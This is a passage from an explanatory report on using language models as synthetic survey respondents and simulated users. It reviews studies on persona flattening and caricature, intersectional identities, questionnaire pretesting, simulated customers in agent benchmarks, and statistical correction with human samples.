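Many companies considering synthetic respondents currently buy answers from opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for money, rather than using probability samples. Opt-in panels have large errors of their own, so a synthetic panel might be less accurate than Pew's human panel but no less accurate than the one a company already uses.

A study led by the London School of Economics compared synthetic respondents with real surveys in the United Kingdom. According to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*, the researchers gave the same questionnaire to 7,755 people through seven services, including opt-in panels and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The services' estimates of how people vote differed by 10 to 20 points, although all had the same quotas. On most questions, the answers from Electric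 Twin, a company that sells synthetic respondents, fell within the range of the human results.

The study is good evidence that the choice of human sample matters, but weaker evidence for synthetic respondents. If human estimates range from 30% to 50%, a synthetic result of 31% falls within that range even if the true figure is 45%. None of the seven services that Research Live lists was a probability panel, so the range shows how much their results differed but not which was right. Electric Twin funded the study, and one of its co-founders helped lead it.

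*Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2*, a marketing document from another seller, StatSocial, puts the typical error at 1 to 3 points for probability panels, 5 to 6 for opt-in panels and 3.3 for StatSocial's own digital twins. If the opt-in range is about right, the 12-point error in Pew's test was roughly twice the error of opt-in panels, while THESEUS's 6.6 points on political questions was only slightly larger. Neither comparison used the same questions for both methods, and a buyer would need one that did.

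Opt-in samples can also have errors that partly cancel. Some members are bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of dealing with them on a survey taken just after the 2024 election. All three made the sample's overestimate of Democratic support slightly larger, because bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Trump, and their false answers had offset part of the error.

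Opt-in samples may themselves contain fraudulent synthetic respondents, so a company that tests a synthetic panel against a cheap opt-in sample may be comparing one language model with another. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month. The same fraud would earn about $22 on Pew's own panel, where members have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month on average.

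Probability samples have problems too. Only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans answer a pollster's calls and texts, according to Morris and colleagues, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that probability sampling no longer guarantees accuracy. Both work for Verasight, which sells probability and non-probability samples. Testers can compare both synthetic and human answers with official records where they exist, such as election results or the number of prescriptions filled.

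## What goes wrong when a model is told to answer as a member of a group

When a model's default human is wrong for a study, naming the right group in the prompt can help. Naming a country usually helped with GPT-4o. Detailed profiles of individuals have worked less well. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two open models the profiles of Americans from the World Values Survey and checked more than 70,000 answers. The profiles brought no clear overall improvement and often made the answers worse.

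### Flattening and caricature

Flattening means that synthetic members of a group differ from one another less than real members do. Caricature means exaggerating whatever sets the group apart. To distinguish the two, researchers compare the variance within groups with the variance between the groups' averages, which together make up the total variance.

Suppose two equally large groups rate their trust in pharmacies on a seven-point scale. They average 3 and 4, with a standard deviation of 1.5 inside each group. The variance within groups is 1.5², or 2.25. Each group's average is 0.5 from the overall average of 3.5, so the variance between groups is 0.25. Group membership therefore accounts for 10% of the total variance. If a model gives averages of 2.5 and 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance within groups falls to 0.25, the variance between them rises to 1, and group membership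 accounts for 80% of the total. An analyst with only the synthetic data would conclude that group membership mostly determines how much people trust pharmacies.

The share alone does not reveal which error a model has made, as some variations on the example show.

| | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Share of variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 and 4 | 1.5 | 10% |
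| Flattening and caricature | 2.5 and 4.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Caricature only | 2.5 and 4.5 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Flattening only | 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Flattening, with groups too close together | 3.25 and 3.75 | 0.25 | 50% |

In the last row, the synthetic groups are only half as far apart as the real ones, yet the share is five times too high.

In extreme cases, real data show shares as inflated as those in the example. In the General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in models' answers, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). For confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5% for people and up to 67% for a model. On a second measure, which does not depend on how researchers code the answers, Claude Sonnet's exaggeration was statistically clear for 22 of 40 combinations of question and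 group.

Using their European respondents, Suchecki and Florès found that the persona as a whole explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini's share was higher than Gemini's because its answers varied less overall. On some questions, including ones about authority and trust, synthetic answers varied at least as much as human ones, so checking the overall spread would not have revealed the problem. The synthetic respondents' views were also more closely related to one another than people's were, varying along the equivalent of about five independent dimensions rather than nearly ten.

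Newer models' answers still vary too little. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 answer questions about immigration and the morality of various behaviours 30 times as each of 2,012 respondents in Singapore. The averages were moderately accurate, but the model understated how much opinions differed.

### Answers that resemble an outsider's

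Writers rarely state their demographics. A blind person's post about immigration will probably not mention blindness, while a text that contains the phrase "a blind person" may well have been written by a sighted person. A prompt that names a group could therefore lead a model to produce what outsiders write about the group instead of what its members write.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers told four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open ones) to speak from the perspective of each identity.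 All replies were free text, with 100 per question from each group and each model. The researchers used six measures, based on wording, meaning or a five-point rating of each reply, to see whether the models' replies were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

The first question was what it is like to have the identity in American society. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Wang and colleagues suspect that White Americans seldom mention their race because they see it as the norm, so text that names it often comes from others. On political questions, the models were closer to outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. One reply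 about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, included the caveat that the speaker might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". No such pattern appeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase one positively.

The errors may be small, because members' and outsiders' own answers often did not differ significantly. The differences were clearer for Black people and Black women, but the models misrepresented some other groups more consistently.

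The evidence for flattening is stronger. All four models gave less varied replies than the human participants on nearly every measure. A hundred replies from either GPT model typically covered only three of the five rating categories. When answering as non-binary people, the models repeatedly brought up the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Real participants described more complicated situations, such as using both "he" and "they".

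Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to raise GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.4, but the replies turned into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as people's. Another was to replace demographic labels with names, which worked better for some groups. With the names "Darnell Pierre" and "Ebony Washington", replies were often closer to those of Black men and women than with the labels, though they still differed. Names made less difference for White people.

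The third remedy was to leave demographics out, which is possible when a team only wants a wide range of ideas, for example about how a new app might cause harm. The researchers prompted models with star signs, personality types, political leanings or short invented biographies about pets and favourite meals. For every model, one or more of these alternatives produced at least as much variety as demographic labels did. The study compared only prompts here, so this result doesn't show how much variety real people would have supplied.

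Ordinary human stereotyping does not fully explain the models' errors. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), people gave their own associations and guessed those of other groups. Their guesses moderately exaggerated real tendencies but preserved much of the diversity. Guesses by GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model had little connection with the groups' actual answers. Fine-tuning on participants' data did not solve the problem, so better prompts alone may not be enough.

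### Measuring caricature without human answers

Few companies will recruit thousands of people to check each persona. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced a cheaper test that uses only the model's own text. GPT-4 wrote forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas on a range of topics. For comparison, it also wrote as "a person" on each topic, and as each persona without a set topic.

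The test has two steps. A classifier first tries to distinguish the persona's text from that of "a person". If it does no better than chance, there is no caricature. Success is not yet a fault, since real groups do differ on some subjects. The second step measures how far the text has moved away from the topic and towards the persona's typical vocabulary:

exaggeration = (s − d) / (p − d)

Here s is the text's similarity to that vocabulary, d is the similarity for "a person" on the same topic, and p is the similarity for the persona with no topic. If d is 0.1, p is 0.5 and s is 0.3, the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the text is only as similar to that vocabulary as the reply for "a person", and a score of 1 means it is as similar as when the persona is given no topic.

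Non-binary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored among the highest for caricature in both settings. When the topic was computers, for example, the non-binary persona wrote about LGBTQ+ activism. In the forum comments, personas of men and women scored low, and broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. Survey designers can apply that result by asking specific questions.

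A low score does not rule out stereotypes. The simulated women scored low even though some of them praised their new vacuum cleaners. The test also includes no human answers, so it cannot show whether real members of a group differ from other people as much as the simulated members do.

### How the prompt is worded and ordered

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways of introducing a persona on five open models, combining three formats with three ways of conveying identity. The formats were a direct instruction ("You are ..."), a third-person one ("Think of ...") and an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about itself. The identity appeared as a label such as "a Hispanic woman", as entries like those on a form, or as a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

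The models wrote self-descriptions as personas with 15 combinations of race and gender. The researchers counted words that appeared significantly more often than in the descriptions by White or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for several groups. Names and the interview format produced the fewest such words in all five models. They also nearly eliminated responses in languages other than English, the language of the prompts. OLMo 2 32B wrote 72% of its self-descriptions in another language when the prompt directly called the persona Hispanic, but none when the prompt used the interview format.

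Lutz and colleagues treated any difference between groups' self-descriptions as undesirable and did not compare the descriptions with those of real people. For survey answers, where groups should differ, they compared the models with real Americans. The prompt's wording affected these answers less than the self-descriptions. With the best model, OLMo 2 7B, most prompts gave an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.14 from the human answers, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The interview format reduced the distance to 0.12, but only when the prompt identified the group with a label or form entry, not when it used a name. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B did worse than random answers under these prompts, because it put more than 99.9% of its probability on one option in 88% of cases.

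Names also carry unintended information. Some surnames common among Black Americans led models to generate characters living in France, such as a history enthusiast from Paris. And a name cannot indicate that someone has impaired vision.

Even the order of the facts in a profile can change a result. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 Americans and asked about 30 policies. They repeated this 100 times, with the same facts in a different random order each time. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates of support ranged from 6 to 20 percentage points across policies, and was at least 10 points for 13 of the 30. For one abortion question, estimated support ranged from 21% to 41%.

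These gaps are between the two most extreme of 100 runs. The standard deviation was only 1 to 4 points, so two orders picked at random would usually give much closer results. Some of the variation may also be randomness that would appear even if the same prompt were run again. GPT-3.5 Turbo is obsolete, but a builder can repeat this test cheaply on any model and report the range.

### People who belong to several groups

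Synthetic respondents seem most useful for groups that surveys rarely reach in large numbers. A single survey from a major American panel may include only about 30 Black Republicans, while a model can simulate a thousand. To be useful, the model has to account for both their race and their party.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested this on 1,791 profiles with one, two or three traits, such as race, party, religion and income. They had eight models estimate how 1,000 people with each profile would answer questions from 15 Pew surveys, then compared the estimates with the answers of real groups of at least 20 people.

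Among real people, the effects of two traits roughly add up. If 60% of the population supports a policy, along with 80% of one group and 30% of another, a good estimate for people in both groups is

80 + 30 − 60 = 50%

The researchers checked how often this sum predicted a combined group's answers better than either trait alone. For people, the sum was better 44% of the time, close to the 49% maximum possible with sampling noise if traits added perfectly. For GPT-4o mini, it was better 9% of the time, compared with a maximum of 30%.

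A second test used the models' errors to see which traits affected their answers. If both traits matter, the error for the pair should combine the errors for each trait. Instead, across the eight models, the error for one trait alone explained the pair's error better than the combination did in 75% to 82% of cases. That rate would be about 40% for a model that combined traits perfectly and 84% for one that ignored a trait completely. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, tested on two of the surveys, did no better than older models. With three traits, combining all three errors gave the best explanation in no more than 10% of cases.

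The trait that dominates a model's answers is often the wrong one. In five of the models, gender dominated 12.5 percentage points more often than it should have, and race 9.5 points less often. Race was underweighted even in a survey about racial issues. Llama 3.1 8B already underweighted race before post-training, so for that model the cause lies in pretraining.

The model's estimates for single traits are also wrong, so making it combine traits properly would not be enough. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos added up GPT-4o mini's single-trait estimates, the average error (total variation distance) for pairs of traits rose slightly, from 23.8 to 24.7 points. When they added up real survey results for each trait instead, the error fell to 6.2. A company that already has human answers from Black Americans and from Republicans can therefore estimate the answers of Black Republicans better with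 simple arithmetic than with this model.

It is less clear whether rare combinations are especially hard for models. Shor and colleagues conclude that they are. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 9 for all respondents, but it was 29 for Republicans as a whole, so the difficulty seems to come from party rather than rarity. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found larger errors for rare profiles at first, but the pattern disappeared once they accounted for the small number of real people behind each comparison.

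Unlike most results on flattening, theirs showed too much disagreement within the simulated groups. This may be because they asked for percentages among 1,000 people, and models tend to spread their answers more when estimating percentages than when answering as one person.

### Which facts about a person help

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) tested whether adding more demographic facts makes a synthetic respondent more faithful, as builders often assume. It tested 11 open models on two American surveys and three commercial models on one of those surveys. Every prompt included eight of a real person's earlier answers, along with that person's demographic profile, somebody else's profile or no profile.

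The value of a profile depends on what the survey is for and whether the model has earlier answers to work from. With earlier answers, the person's own profile reduced the typical open model's error in predicting individual answers by only 1% to 3%. It improved population estimates by less than one point, and a random person's profile did about as well. Without earlier answers, either kind of profile improved population estimates by 8 to 10 points, so much of the benefit comes from having any profile at all.

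Comparisons between groups improved most, but only when the model was given the right profile. The table shows how many of the real differences of at least five points between groups in the Pew survey the typical open model reproduced.

| Added to the person's earlier answers | Differences reproduced |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% |
| Own profile, 15 facts | 42% |
| Own profile, 10 facts | 40% |
| Random respondent's profile, 15 facts | 12% |
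| Census record of someone else, 10 facts | 13% |
| Synthetic persona, 4 facts | 18% |

An ordinary regression with the same 15 facts and earlier answers reproduced 82%, although it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions. The best language models, including the commercial ones, reproduced about 60%.

Much of the improvement came from the label in the prompt. Americans with incomes of at least $100,000 are 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or funds outside a retirement account than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. After the researchers shuffled the profiles, synthetic respondents with these two income labels differed by 51 points. When they regrouped the same answers by people's real incomes, the difference was 2 points. A panel can therefore pass the common test of reproducing known group differences while using little of the information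 about the individuals it is based on.

Labels worked well for people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, where the typical model reproduced 76% of differences, but it reproduced only 22% of differences in attitudes. The models also reversed some differences. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the 11 models put atheists ahead.

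Most differences were also too small, typically about a fifth of their real size. This finding and the evidence of caricature can both be true because the studies measure different things. Wang, Shan and Ku counted only differences that were large among real people, so they would have missed any that a model invented. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that GPT-4o mini exaggerated the influence of traits that matter little, such as gender, but not the influence of race or religion. A group label can also explain too much of the variation even when the differences between groups are too small, as in the last row of the variance example.

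More detailed descriptions have had mixed results. Interviews improved the digital twins built by Park and colleagues, but Peng and colleagues still found stereotyping in the twins they built. Invented details can make estimates worse. When Wang, Shan and Ku expanded a synthetic persona from four facts to nine, including an exact age, occupation and city, the model's population estimates were worse than when it had no profile.

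A model can also give extra details more weight than a stated identity. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) studied how three small open models represent their users. One model treated a user as a woman after he discussed clothing design, even though he had said he was a man. A hobby added to make a persona more lifelike might have a similar effect.

A survey company can therefore choose which facts to include in a profile based on the comparisons it plans to publish. Removing religion, for example, mainly harmed comparisons between religious groups, where the share of differences reproduced fell from 23% to 13%. Leaving facts out gives only limited privacy protection. Four demographic facts singled out only 0.1% of the people in the Pew data, but adding the eight earlier answers raised that share to 90%.

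## Simulated users in design research and in tests of AI agents

A synthetic user has to keep up a conversation or work through a product, while a synthetic respondent only has to pick an answer. Design teams interview synthetic users in place of customers, survey designers try out questionnaires on them, and AI developers have them play customers when testing agents.

### Interviewing a synthetic user

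Maria Rosala and Kate Moran of Nielsen Norman Group, a user research firm, tried Synthetic Users' product and personas they had made in ChatGPT, according to ArnoldIT's *Market Research Shortcut* (2024). They compared the answers with three real studies. Scott's *Nielsen Norman* reports that the synthetic users said they had finished every online course they took. Real people gave answers like "three out of seven" and explained that they had changed jobs or that the content had disappointed them. According to Radical Product, the synthetic users also praised discussion forums, which real students avoided and called "contrived", and liked product concepts that real users questioned. A team that relied on these interviews might build a forum and never learn that students drop out. However, Nielsen Norman Group makes its money from user research, and these accounts give examples without counting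 how often the answers were wrong.

For *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 researchers to bring a transcript from one of their own recent interview studies. Each then spent 30 to 45 minutes asking GPT-4 Turbo similar questions while it played a participant. Most were sceptical at first, then surprised at how familiar the answers were. One researcher recognised in them older people's complaint that care homes give them little say over their routines.

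After several turns, the researchers noticed that the model's answers, which averaged more than 350 words, contained few specific people, places or events. One answer to a researcher studying gig work included an "unsafe neighborhood", but without enough context to analyse how gender and race affect safety. Real drivers had gone off on tangents about things like a car breaking down on a Saturday evening, and an artist had volunteered that his creative process starts with drugs.

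One researcher's test also revealed a default human. The model first played a low-income Latina from Texas who had just been admitted to an Ivy League university, then an admitted applicant with no stated background. The Latina student's answers dwelt on what her community lacked and overlooked its strengths. The applicant with no stated background had started preparing early, had plenty of resources and family support, and mainly worried about deadlines.

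The researchers knew which answers came from the model, and those answers might have fared better in a blind comparison. But the researchers had real transcripts to compare them with. A company that interviews only synthetic users would have no such check and could keep rewording the prompt until the answers matched its expectations.

Controlled evidence on interviews is scarce. In *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, Lewis and Sauro found 12 peer-reviewed papers published since 2023, and only one, by Kapania and colleagues, was about user research. They counted 9 encouraging findings and 14 discouraging ones. Synthetic and human answers often correlated, but every finding on the spread of answers or the depth of free text was discouraging. Most of the papers tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the count is a poor guide to newer models.

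Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Synthetic Participants Generated by Large Language Models*, reviewed 182 studies and found that changing the model, the prompt or the participant descriptions improved results only modestly. One of the four basic problems they identify is "misleading believability", which fits the researchers' first impressions of GPT-4 Turbo.

Even less is known about usability tests, which measure what people do with a product. Lewis and Sauro found no peer-reviewed experiments directly on quantitative user research. However, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yuxuan Lu and colleagues that compared simulated shoppers with records of real online shopping sessions. The simulated shoppers' sequences of actions differed substantially from those of real shoppers.

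### Trying out a questionnaire

Survey designers usually test new questions on a few people before fieldwork. They want to know whether people understand each question and whether the answers will be informative, since a question that everyone answers the same way wastes space.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested whether digital twins can predict which questions will be informative. They built a twin of each of the 1,271 people who took the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey by giving GPT-4.1 the person's demographic details and answers to 258 questions. On July 8, 2026, before fieldwork for the next survey began, they registered the twins' answers to 22 questions that had not been in the 2025 survey. Afterwards, 1,161 residents answered the same questions, so the model could not have memorised their answers. Ten of the questions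 had appeared in the 2024 survey, but leaving them out did not weaken the main result.

The researchers ranked the questions by the twins' answers and again by the residents' answers, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between a question's two ranks and there are n questions without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + d_n²) / (n(n² − 1))

Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The last column below shows how well two random halves of the residents agreed with each other.

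| Questions ranked by | Twins and residents | Two halves of the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

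The twins ranked questions by average answer much better than two simple statistical predictions from the 2025 data, which scored about 0.2. The twins were worse at ranking questions by how much the answers varied, and a designer needs this ranking to find questions that everyone answers alike.

The results for group differences are less useful than they look. The rankings run from questions where city residents give much lower answers than county residents to questions where they give much higher ones, so a model can score well by getting the direction right. A designer who wants the questions that best separate two groups needs to know the size of the difference, regardless of direction. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the difference alone, the correlation fell to 0.48 for city and county, −0.05 for race and 0.07 for employment.

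The twins' percentages were often far off. They predicted that 85% of residents walk a few times a week, but only 16% gave that answer. They also predicted that 4% would know nothing about Homeland, a Baltimore neighbourhood, but the true figure was 56%.

In *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026), Sturgis, Roberts and Robinson tested whether simulated respondents can find faulty questions, which Bafna and colleagues did not test. The study used 20 questions with deliberate faults and, for comparison, 7 from the European Social Survey. The best method simulated cognitive testing, in which testers explore how people understand a question and arrive at an answer. It found 75% of the known problems and raised few false alarms.

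That figure may be optimistic, because it comes from the best of several methods and planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. Open-weight models found more faults than other models but were much worse at telling flawed questions from good ones. Still, checking 20 questions took less than an hour and cost a few dollars, and a designer can reread each flagged question and dismiss false alarms.

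Language models can also rewrite survey questions for people to judge. Adhikari, Cannanure and colleagues (2025) used them to adapt an American climate survey for South Africa. The 116 South Africans who compared the two versions rated the adapted questions slightly more favourably.

### One model as another model's customer

An AI customer service agent has to deal with people who forget their order number or change their minds. Hiring people to test every new version is slow and expensive, so developers often use a second model to simulate the customer.

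τ-Bench, a widely used test of AI agents, works this way. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one task, the customer has just bought a 500 ml water bottle and wants to exchange it for a 1,000 ml one, in a different material if necessary. The simulated customer receives these instructions, but the agent does not. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up the order, follow the shop's policies and change the database. It passes if the final database exactly matches the correct one and its replies include all the information the task requires.

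Seshadri and colleagues showed that an agent's score depends on which model plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulator. The agent passed 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. A developer who changes simulators between two tests could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

They then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. They chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels defined by how often the agent had passed a task in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% with the simulated customer, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

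That looks like a small error, but errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. On tasks that the agent had never passed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks it had passed 60% of the time, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. To stop such errors from cancelling, the researchers calculated

calibration error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|

where h and s are the agent's success rates with human and simulated customers at each level, and w is that level's share of the human conversations.

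| Customers | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| White speakers of Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
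| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The researchers had removed names and personality traits from the instructions, so the simulated user was the model's default human. Its 50% success rate nearly matched that of White speakers of Standard American English but was about 11 points higher than that of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between these two groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of race, because it recruited only White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other.

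Among people aged 18 to 34, the simulator was the worst match for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indians. That ranking is less certain, because India's calibration error was only 1.3 points higher than Nigeria's and each figure is based on about 40 people. Differences in the agent's success between countries were not statistically significant.

Even a perfect simulator would show some calibration error, because different groups of people get different results. To measure this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-Bench tasks, in three separate batches. On a similar measure, the batches of people differed from one another by 8.1 points, while GPT-4o differed from people by 9.6 and GPT-5.1 by 17.2. Some simulators may therefore predict overall success nearly as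 well as another group of people would, while others do much worse.

The simulators' behaviour was less realistic. In the conversations that Seshadri and colleagues collected, simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Among the failed conversations the researchers examined, the customer was solely to blame in 62% of those with people and 40% of those with simulators. A developer who studies only simulated failures may therefore fix the agent's mistakes but overlook misunderstandings with customers.

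Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers tended to give all their information at once and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. The researchers scored how closely the simulators matched people on a scale from 0 to 100, combining behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, while the best of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 47 and 67.

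Simulators also rated agents more favorably than people did. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 scored the agent higher by 18% of the rating scale overall and by 55% for how human it seemed.

In both studies, paid participants played customers with an invented problem. Someone whose own refund has gone missing may be less patient, so the difference between simulated and real customers could be larger than either study measured.

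More detailed prompts reduce the simulator's error for some groups and increase it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to limit its politeness, its calibration error fell by about 5 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6 for Indians, but rose by about 2 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, but adding equivalent Kenyan details increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6.

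### How tuning could favour the default user

Developers can also use simulated customers to improve an agent. They test changes to the agent in many conversations and keep those that raise its success rate. If the simulated customers are all alike, this process selects changes that work for that kind of customer.

Suppose a new version of an agent checks the order details before acting. This lowers its success rate by 2 percentage points with customers who explain everything clearly, because some conversations go on too long, but raises it by 10 points with those who leave something out. If 40% of real customers leave something out, the change improves overall success by 2.8 points (0.6 × −2 + 0.4 × 10). If the simulated customers always explained everything, the test would show a loss of 2 points, and the developer would reject the change. After many such decisions, the agent could work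 best for customers who behave like the simulator's default human.

Seshadri and colleagues warn that agents optimised for simulated users may fail people who communicate differently, but no study cited here has shown this happening. Their own study tested one fixed agent and did not tune it. Some related evidence comes from training simulators. HumanLM's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes a training method that steadily improved a model's score on 10,000 synthetic user responses but barely improved it on about 10,000 real ones. Developers who looked only at the synthetic results would have thought the method worked. A direct test would tune one agent with simulated customers and another with real ones, then compare how well each serves different groups.

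### Which tasks suit a simulated user

*Beyond human proxies* (Wallius and Lehtonen, 2026) proposes judging the usefulness of language models in user research by realism, novelty and effort. Some tasks need little realism because a person can check the result without knowing whether a real user would have said the same thing. An agent that refunds the wrong order has a fault whether the request came from a real customer or a simulated one. If a model flags a survey question as ambiguous, the survey designer can read the question and check.

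Simulated users may also be useful for rehearsing interviews, because a researcher can notice a leading question or an awkward transition even if the answers are invented. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) notes that less is known about how such answers help researchers reflect on their methods before they interview people.

Simulated users are a poor choice when a study needs evidence of what real people do or think, such as how many students finish a course, whether customers like a new product, or how often an agent will succeed with older speakers of a particular dialect. They are also a poor choice for interviews meant to uncover something the team has not thought of, since the most useful parts of real interviews were often tangents and unexpected disclosures.

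Lewis and Sauro see the most promise where a company has repeatedly surveyed the same kind of people and their answers are stable. In that case, the model is an easier way to search existing data, and the company should not treat the model's answers as predictions of anything new.

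## Combining synthetic answers with answers from people

Verasight's error barely moved when it went from 500 agents to 5,000, and a formula from Hou and Wang shows why. If M synthetic respondents give answers with variance σ², and the model's long-run average is off by b, then

average squared error = σ²/M + b²

Increasing the number of synthetic respondents (M) reduces only the sampling error, not the model's bias (b). If a model outputs "yes" half the time and the true rate is 5 percentage points higher or lower, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 7.1 points with 100 synthetic respondents, 5.2 with 1,000 and 5.0 with a million. Researchers need answers from people to estimate b.

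### Correcting a synthetic average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small human sample to measure the model's error and remove it. For example, a pharmacy might want to know how many of its patients want text reminders. It asks 500 patients chosen at random, and 52% say yes. It then uses a model to simulate the same 500 patients' answers, and 61% of the simulated answers are yes, which is 9 points too high. When the model simulates answers for 20,000 other patients from the same records, 60% are yes. The corrected estimate is 60 − 9 = 51%.

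The same calculation can start from the human average, Ȳ. With f̄ₙ as the synthetic average for the n people who answered and f̄_N as the synthetic average for N other profiles,

estimate = Ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄ₙ)

The weight λ is 1 in the pharmacy example, and at 0 the model has no influence. The model predicted slightly more interest among the 500 patients than among patients in general (61% compared with 60%), which suggests that the sample happened to include a few too many people who like reminders. The formula therefore lowers the estimate from 52% to 51%.

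Even a badly biased model can be used, because its bias appears in both synthetic averages and cancels. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, set out conditions for this. The people and the extra profiles must come from the same population, or the researcher must have valid weights to make them comparable. The model must also not have learned from the answers in the sample. With λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average across possible samples, although the estimate from any one sample can still be off.

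### How much the correction gains

The benefit is a smaller margin of error, and its size depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If σ_Y² is the variance of people's answers, σ_f² the variance of the model's answers and σ_Yf the covariance between them,

variance = (σ_Y² − 2λσ_Yf + λ²σ_f²)/n + λ²σ_f²/N

With unlimited synthetic profiles the last term disappears, and the best weight is λ = σ_Yf/σ_f². The variance is then σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. A survey without a model would need this many people to be as precise:

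effective sample = n / (1 − ρ²)

The table applies the formula to 500 people. The last column shows the result when the researcher sets λ to 1 and the twins' answers vary as much as people's do.

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective sample, best weight | Effective sample, weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 | 313 |
| 0.4 | 595 | 417 |
| 0.6 | 781 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 1,389 | 1,250 |

So a full correction with a weak model can be worse than ignoring the model. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in real surveys. According to Hou and Wang, a weight of 1 reduced the effective sample size, while a tuned weight increased it by at most about 14%.

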